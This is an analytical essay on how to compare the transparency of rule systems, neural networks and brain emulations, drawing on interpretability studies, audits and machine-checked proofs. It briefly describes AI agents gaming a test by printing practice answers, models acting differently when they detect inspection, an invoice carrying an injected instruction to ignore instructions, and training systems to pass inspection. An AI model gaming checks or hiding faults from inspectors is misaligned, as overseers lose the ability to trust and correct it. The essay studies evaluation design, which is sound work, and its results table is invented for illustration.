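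Gross and colleagues also found that the same kind of proof gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any account of a network's mechanism.

Proof length could provide a common scale for different architectures, at least for simple claims. One such claim is that no flower without deciduous foliage counts as a hollyhock. A black-box test of this claim needs eight runs, one for each combination of the other three features. For the rule list, an inspector only has to read two rules, since rule 1 requires deciduous foliage and rule 2 rejects every flower that lacks it. For the neuron, the inspector only has to add the other weights, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and see that the total is below 5. The inspector could count the operations in all three arguments.

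Larger systems are a problem because small unexplained errors can add up. If 10,000 parts each have an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 100, but a proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it can rule out the worst case. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues got a worst-case error so far above the real one that the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. The problem would probably be worse for an emulated brain because it has vast numbers of slightly different neurons and synapses.

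A proof may also be long because nobody has found a shorter one, rather than because the system is opaque. A proof cannot cover a claim that nobody can state formally, such as that a system "would not deceive its operators". For now, proof length is a useful measure only for narrow claims about rule systems and small networks.

### Checked without being understood

A proof can establish a claim without showing people why it is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Like a rule system, it consists entirely of explicit symbolic statements.

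People established within a day that the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they compared the theorem with a standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent checking programs on the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Another checker took about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

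A person who read one line of the proof every three seconds, without sleeping, would need more than a year and a half to finish it. Jay (2026) writes in the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument made up 6.6 percent of the proof, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed.

Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take under three days to read at the same speed. Volunteers had already tried automatically deleting unused code from the original, but that would have removed only about 8 percent of it. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from reorganising and rewriting the argument, which fits the finding by Gross and colleagues that shorter proofs require more understanding.

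However, Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition with documentation and a navigation guide. It has about 300,000 lines and is four times as long as the compact edition.

Neither edition gives mathematicians an explanation they can easily follow. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the original, written with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, two days after the announcement, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The original proof is therefore completely transparent about whether each step follows, but much less transparent about which new ideas made the proof possible.

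People can also read an argument without being able to tell that it is wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that on the same day another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same result, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems within hours.

A checked proof shows that a readable proof is correct only if the two match. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an AI result about fluid flow did not match the written proof. The written proof might therefore be wrong even though the Lean proof passed every check. Readable explanations of neural networks may likewise fail to match what the networks compute.

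### Names, diagrams and search tools

Within days, people had built tools for exploring the 17 million lines. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated guide that divides the argument into 14 components, connected by diagrams. Rubinstein counts nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in the full proof, and the guide links 107 of them to the Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a searchable map that draws each file as a rectangle and colours it by its predicted field of mathematics. These tools don't change the proof, but they let a reader find the main estimate without opening thousands of files.

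The tools can also be wrong. The map's field labels come from a classifier that agrees with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates average at least about 25 percent.

The commenter on the MIRI post who warned about misleading variable names objects to comments and even the spacing of code for the same reason. In the programming language C, for example, someone might write:

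```
if (signed_by_manager)
    record_payment();
    send_money();
```

The spacing makes it look as if both actions require a signature, but without braces around them, only the first does, and the program sends the money every time. The commenter adds that removing all the names, comments and spacing would cut the code's transparency in half. Another commenter's reply implies that a type checker or a proof checker avoids this dilemma because it ignores names and comments.

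The value of labels therefore depends on how often they are right. Suppose reviewers answer 60 percent of questions correctly without labels, 90 percent with correct labels and 20 percent with wrong ones. Labels help on average if fewer than about 43 percent of them are wrong. Researchers could measure the actual percentages by giving different groups of reviewers the same system with its original labels, no labels or some labels swapped. This would show how much of the transparency of a rule system such as MYCIN comes from its rules and how much from its English words. Even labels that help on average could be dangerous if an attacker chose which ones to falsify.

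The design of the display matters in the same way. Muehlhauser cites a report that an unclear display on an American warship was part of the reason its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane.

### When the inspector is an AI

An AI inspector can read far more than a person can. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write programs describing 1,664 attention heads in four language models. An attention head is a component that determines which other words the model draws on as it processes each word. The job used about 35 million input tokens and cost about $150, or 9 cents per head. At that price, an AI could read the original Riemann proof for less than $1,000, assuming ten tokens per line.

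For each head, Claude received a summary of which words the head linked most strongly, wrote a Python program to predict the links from the text alone, and revised it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. Hayes and colleagues scored each program by how much its predictions overlapped with the head's real attention:

overlap = sum of the smaller values / sum of the larger values.

If a head divides its attention 0.6 and 0.4 between two words and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43 percent. With the best available program for each head, the average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2 and 79 percent for the largest model, Llama-3B.

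But for 96 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, a program that Claude had written for a different head fitted better than the head's own. Using the better programs raised TinyLlama's average overlap by 39 percentage points. Claude had produced a useful collection of descriptions but had mostly failed to match them to the right heads. Some programs also contained patterns that the real head did not have, such as a diagonal line of attention.

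The researchers then replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent after they had replaced only 5 to 10 percent of the heads, so it matters what a program does.

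Comparing replacement with deletion is more revealing. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Many of the best-matched heads apparently contribute little, so a program can replace one successfully without explaining anything important. Replacement did less damage than deletion once it extended to heads that mattered more. But the programs describe only which tokens a head attends to, and the model's own weights still determine what information the head takes from those tokens.

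AI inspectors make other mistakes that people make. In the AuditBench tests, the agent often ignored its most useful tools. Names can mislead language models too. Gemma stopped making its mistake about a random-number function when researchers renamed the inputs. Unlike a group of human reviewers, copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, so asking a thousand of them may be little better than asking one.

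If transparency is measured by the gap between E and E₀, a better inspector doesn't necessarily make a system more transparent, because an AI that is better at reading internals may also be better at testing from the outside. In AuditBench, the most successful tools let the agent try many prompts at once.

People also have to decide whether to believe an AI inspector's reports. Mathematicians could accept Claude's 17 million lines without trusting Claude because independent programs had checked every step. Researchers can test a program for an attention head by putting it in the model, although the test covers only the text they try. If an AI reports in ordinary language that an emulated person or another AI is honest, no comparable check exists, so people relying on the report need other evidence that the inspector is right.

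## What a fair measure across architectures would require

Researchers who compare many kinds of model often avoid comparing their transparency. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. They ranked the methods by accuracy, but write that interpretability cannot be compared consistently and objectively across kinds of model. They therefore compared interpretability only among models of the same kind, counting nonzero weights in linear models and nodes in trees.

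They also labelled each method with one of Lipton's three criteria: trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and a method that looks up the most similar past cases as algorithmically transparent. Because each kind of model meets a different criterion, the labels cannot be used to rank the models by transparency. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats complexity separately for models based on rules, feature importance and stored examples.

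### A measure that ignores what the model is made of

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. They split each prediction into the average prediction, a separate effect for each feature, and a remainder that comes from interactions between features. They then measure:

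- *features used*, the number of features that can change the prediction
- *interaction strength*, the share of the variation in predictions that the separate effects leave unexplained
- *main effect complexity*, roughly how many numbers it takes to draw each feature's separate effect with straight lines

Suppose that all sixteen combinations in the hollyhock example are equally likely. Deciduous foliage (x1) raises the share of yes answers from 0 to 5 in 8. Heart-shaped leaves (x2) raise it from 1 in 8 to 4 in 8, and each of the other two features raises it from 2 in 8 to 3 in 8. The average and the separate effects add up to

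0.3125 + 0.625(x1 − 0.5) + 0.375(x2 − 0.5) + 0.125(x3 − 0.5) + 0.125(x4 − 0.5).

The sum gives 0.56 for the hollyhock (1, 0, 1, 1), when the right answer is 1. It gives 0.31 for (0, 1, 1, 1), which is not a hollyhock and should get 0. Over all sixteen combinations, the sum explains 65 percent of the variation, so the interaction strength is 0.35. The function uses four features, and each effect needs only one straight line.

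The rule list, the tree and the neuron all get the same three scores because they give the same answers. So would an emulated botanist who sorted the plants correctly, or a program that did so with a million lines of unnecessary code. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure, and that even a short decision tree can get high complexity scores.

The measures do predict how well a simple summary of a model's behaviour will work. When Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict white wine quality, one result was a support vector machine, a type of model few people would call readable. It had an interaction strength of 0 and a main effect complexity of 1, so one number per chemical property was enough to describe it. The most accurate model had an interaction strength of 0.64, so a chart of each property's average effect would be a poor guide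 to its predictions for particular wines.

These measures therefore describe the task a system performs, and they could help organisers check that two systems perform equally complicated tasks. They are less suitable for finding rare dangers. The software tests whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature in a sample of cases and checking whether the prediction changes. If the feature matters in one case in a million, a sample of 500 has about one chance in 2,000 of revealing it.

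### Equal capability on the same task

A fair measure has to assess how systems work internally, but it should not score a system higher simply because it can do less. When GPT-4o answered questions about printed models, it had far more trouble with the network TabPFN than with a linear regression. Singh and colleagues, who ran that test, also ranked 483 models by how well they predicted, with 0 as the best possible average rank and 1 as the worst. TabPFN's rank was 0.16, while the most readable standard models had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. TabPFN may have been harder to read because it is a network, or because it captured more of the patterns in the data.

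One way to separate these explanations is to choose a task that every system can do perfectly. Slack and colleagues did this with artificial data sets on which trees, regressions and networks all reached 100 percent accuracy. Another way is to compare systems that make equally large errors, as Gao and colleagues did when they measured circuits in their sparse and ordinary networks at a range of error levels.

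The second method works on harder tasks and produces a curve instead of a single comparison. The curve matters because Gao and colleagues found that making a network sparser gives it simpler circuits but worse predictions, while making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Someone who compared one sparse network with one ordinary network without matching them could get almost any result by choosing their sizes.

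Equally accurate systems can behave differently. If two systems each give the wrong yes-or-no answer in 5 percent of cases, they can disagree in up to 10 percent, and those may be the cases that matter for safety. The organisers should check that the systems agree on safety-critical cases. They should also build several equally accurate versions of each system, since one tree or network may be unusually hard to read. Guidotti and colleagues similarly recommend comparing equally accurate models to find those that are also interpretable and fair.

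When one kind of system can't reach the required accuracy, the comparison should report how far it falls short. Jo and colleagues found that their fair decision trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models, a gap they call the "price of interpretability."

### A stated question, inspector and budget

Since transparency is relative to a question, the organisers have to set the question before anyone inspects the systems. Otherwise, people can answer an easy question and report it as the answer to a harder one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a common example. Researchers show they can read a concept from a network's activations, then present this as evidence that the network computes with that concept. But the network might carry the information without using it.

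The result also depends on the inspector. In AuditBench, the inspector was always the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which stopped investigating after writing 25,000 tokens. This makes the test easy to repeat. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not count the tools' output toward that limit, so a tool that sent a hundred prompts to the model under test used very little of it. A fair limit would include the tools' computation, because otherwise an inspector can appear efficient by moving the work into a tool.

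Singh and colleagues checked how much their scores depended on the inspector by replacing GPT-4o with two other language models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.83 and 0.85. Similar AI inspectors therefore mostly agree about which printed models are readable, but Singh and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would agree.

If the same people inspect every architecture, the result partly measures their training. A specialist in neural networks, for example, would probably do badly on MYCIN's Lisp code. Specialists should therefore inspect the architecture they know, and each group should have about the same amount of experience.

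### Credit only for what the internals add

A fair measure would subtract the black-box baseline, measured with equally skilled inspectors and the same budget. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made beating this baseline the goal of its research. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers how to estimate the probability that an AI does something catastrophic. Running the AI on random inputs is the obvious method, but it is very slow if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation of the system shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples in total, whereas estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. At a billion samples a second, the first method would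 take a few milliseconds and the second about 30 years.

ARC's standard is that a method based on a system's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling when both use the same amount of computation. This standard applies to any architecture because computation is a common unit. The explanation does not have to make sense to people and can be as large as the system itself, so the standard measures what an algorithm can learn from the system's internals.

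ARC noticed a loophole in its first version of this standard, which was that the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. The revised version requires an estimate in a randomly chosen context, so writing down one number is no longer enough. The AI agents in Singh and colleagues' study exploited the same loophole by designing models that printed the answers to the practice questions. Organisers should therefore choose the type of question in advance but draw the specific cases only after the inspectors have finished their tools.

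Few methods meet ARC's standard so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with wide layered networks with random weights, but leaves very deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems. For one trained network with only 432 parameters, ARC's *AlgZoo* says that even matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same standard to random logical formulas, estimating how many true/false assignments satisfy every clause. The standard is therefore one of the few that people have tried on both logic and networks, though random formulas are very different from useful rule systems.

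### The same score after harmless rewriting

If a system's transparency score changes when someone rewrites the system without changing what it does, the score partly measures notation. Singh and colleagues examined ten of the best models their agents designed and found that in eight, the agents had improved the display separately from the model itself. Printing the same model in an older style could make it look less transparent.

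Organisers can test for this by rewriting each system in several equivalent ways. They can reorder rules whose order makes no difference, double a neuron's weights and threshold, or renumber the neurons of an emulation. They can also replace every name in a rule system with a code, as long as they give inspectors a glossary. Without one, inspectors would lose the information that correct names contain. If only the rule system has correct names, that advantage should count in its favour.

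Explanations need the same check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how researchers altered a network's inputs so that its output stayed the same while the map of which parts of the input mattered changed arbitrarily. Anyone who trusted the map would have reported two different reasons for the same decision.

### A control that must fail

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately tested a great many points without correcting for chance. Positive results from the same method in a living brain therefore can't be trusted.

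Random networks are the equivalent for AI. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what each autoencoder feature responded to, then used the description to judge which words in new examples would activate it. If this test measured what the models had learned, the random copies should have failed it, but in the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

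The descriptions of the random networks' features could have been correct. Those features tended to respond to one word or a few, which is easy to describe correctly and needs no learning. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The usual score did not measure this difference, so a high score was evidence that features were easy to describe but not that the network had learned them.

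In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool instead of the network. They fixed parts of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing a model's knowledge.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth type found 43 percent. A tool can therefore reproduce a network's activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produce them.

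The control has to lack the information that the question is about. A random network is a poor control for a rule system, and so is a copy of MYCIN with its conclusions shuffled, because a reader could still describe the shuffled rules correctly. A control that would work for all three architectures is to give some inspectors the internals of a different version of the system from the one they are testing. If half the versions, chosen at random, have a hidden fault, those internals give them no information about whether the version they are testing has it. If these inspectors still beat the black-box baseline, they must be relying on something else, such as general experience with that kind of system or a hint in the file names.

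### Several sizes and equal spending on tools

In Heap and colleagues' control, random networks with 70 million parameters scored clearly lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Testing only small models would have made the result look more reassuring. A ranking of architectures can also change with size. Suppose the work of inspecting a rule base grows with the square of its size, because rules interact in pairs, while the work of inspecting a network grows in proportion to its size. If the rule base takes a tenth as long to inspect at first, the two take equally long once both are ten times larger. Organisers therefore need results at three or more sizes to say anything about a trend.

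Differences in tools can distort the comparison as much as differences in size. Researchers have recently done far more work on tools for inspecting neural networks than on tools for large rule bases, and none on tools for emulations of human brains, because no such emulations exist. A network might score best today because thousands of people have worked on inspecting networks. To compare the architectures themselves, organisers could give each group of specialists the same money and time to build tools for its own kind of system.

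AI agents might make this practical. Singh and colleagues' agents used about 70 million tokens to design 467 models meant to be easy for AI to read. When other agents used ten of the best models for data analysis, the quality of one agent's work rose by 73 percent and that of the strongest agent's by 8 percent. A tool's benefit evidently depends on who uses it, so its builders should know who the inspector will be.

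"Equal" could also mean an equal share of what each system took to build. ARC suggests that finding an explanation of a network should take no more computation than training it. Under that rule, the developers of a large network could spend far more on tools than the developers of a rule base. An equal share would suit a developer who wants to know how much safety adds to development costs, but an equal amount is fairer for comparing architectures.

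### A worked comparison

Imagine three systems that control a simulated fly and decide whether it eats a mixture described by 20 tastes. One is a rule system, one is a trained network and one is an emulation of a fly's brain. They agree on practically all ordinary mixtures. The organisers have two questions:

- *Exception:* does the system accept any mixture that contains a certain poison?
- *Learning:* will it stop rejecting the poison after a simulated week of feeding?

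They could run the comparison as follows.

1. Publish the questions and the scoring method.
2. Build many versions of each system, half of which have the property in question.
3. Give each group of specialists the same budget to build tools, and let them practise on separate versions.
4. Let half the inspectors run and reset the systems without opening them, and give the other half the internals as well.
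5. Record everyone's answers after 10 hours and after 100 hours, counting the tools' computation as part of the time.
6. Repeat the test with rewritten systems, with internals from the wrong version, and at two other sizes.

The table shows invented results for one size. In each cell, the first number is the error rate without the internals and the second is the error rate with them. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

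| Question and time | Rule system | Neural network | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception, 10 hours | 45% → 20% | 45% → 43% | 48% → 48% |
| Exception, 100 hours | 40% → 15% | 40% → 5% | 45% → 38% |
| Learning, 10 hours | 30% → 28% | 30% → 27% | 35% → 20% |
| Learning, 100 hours | 20% → 18% | 10% → 8% | 20% → 5% |

In this story, inspectors quickly find most of the rule system's exceptions by reading it, but some depend on interactions between so many rules that another 90 hours hardly helps. The network's inspectors need most of the first 10 hours to set up their tools, which then work very well. The emulation runs slowly, so inspectors can't test as many mixtures, but its connectome shows which synapses can change, which helps them predict the effects of learning.

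The rule system gains most from inspection in the first row, the network in the second and the emulation in the last two. The average gains over the four rows are 13.5 percentage points for the rule system, 10.5 for the network and 9.25 for the emulation. A single score based on these averages would rank the rule system first, although it leads in only one row. An inspector with 100 hours should prefer the network if they are worried about a hidden exception and the emulation if they are worried about learning.

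The last row also shows why the baseline matters. Inspectors have a final error rate of 8 percent for the network and 18 percent for the rule system, but access to the internals reduces the error by only 2 points in each case, so the network is easier to test but no more transparent on this question.

To distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 15 percent by two standard errors, the organisers would need about 70 inspections for each rate they measure. With three systems, two questions and two levels of access, that is 840 inspections of 100 hours each, or about 42 years of full-time work, before any of the repeats in step 6. AI inspectors are the realistic option, since Sheshadri and colleagues' agent carried out more than 11,000 audits.

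Planting the property is a particular problem for the emulation, because the organisers would have to alter some of its synapses to make it accept the poison. It would then no longer be an exact copy of a fly's brain. The result would show how well people can inspect systems built like brains, but not exactly how well they can inspect a faithful emulation.

### When capability can't be equal

The most serious objection is that equal capability is possible only on small tasks. No rule system can do what a current language model does, and no one has emulated a human brain. Some neural networks can't match current language models either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The Qwen model in the simulatability example has thousands of times as many.

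A language model keeps its other abilities when given a small task, so restricting the task doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company compares a language model with a list of 50 rules for approving payments, and both make the right decision on every test invoice. The language model can also read a request, written on an invoice, to ignore its instructions, while the rule list has no way to represent that request. The two systems are equally capable on the test but not in use, and an inspector would expect the danger to come from the language model's extra ability.

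A developer could fix the level of safety instead of the level of capability, and measure how much each kind of system can do while inspectors can still answer a given safety question with an error rate below, say, 5 percent. This doesn't require a rule system that matches a language model. It would probably show that rule systems far exceed the required standard of inspection while doing a few narrow jobs, and that current language models fail to meet it for questions about hidden goals. It would not show whether a rule system as capable as a language model would be any easier to inspect.

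The only evidence on whether rule systems would keep their lead at larger sizes would be the trend across the sizes tested. If they kept the same lead as the tasks became a thousand times larger, and people understood why, it would be reasonable to expect the lead to continue for a while. If the lead shrank at each step, as the gap in Heap and colleagues' control did, results from small systems would not show how large ones compare.

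### When inspection changes the system

All the error rates above hold only if a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Recent language models often consider whether they are being tested, and an emulated person could suspect it too. A rule system would react to inspection only if one of its rules depended on some sign of inspection, and an inspector could search for such a rule.

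This makes access to the internals more useful, because a system that isn't running can't react when someone reads its stored weights or synapses. The organisers could measure the benefit by including versions that accept the poison only when there is no sign of a test. Inspectors without access to the internals should do little better than guess on these versions, so any success by inspectors with access could be credited almost entirely to transparency.

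Pausing a system does not stop developers from training it to pass inspection. If they keep only the versions that inspectors approve, they may end up with systems whose faults those inspectors can't see. An error rate measured beforehand would then be too low. The organisers would have to withhold some tools from anyone who trains or selects the systems, and remeasure the error rates with those tools whenever the developers changed their methods.
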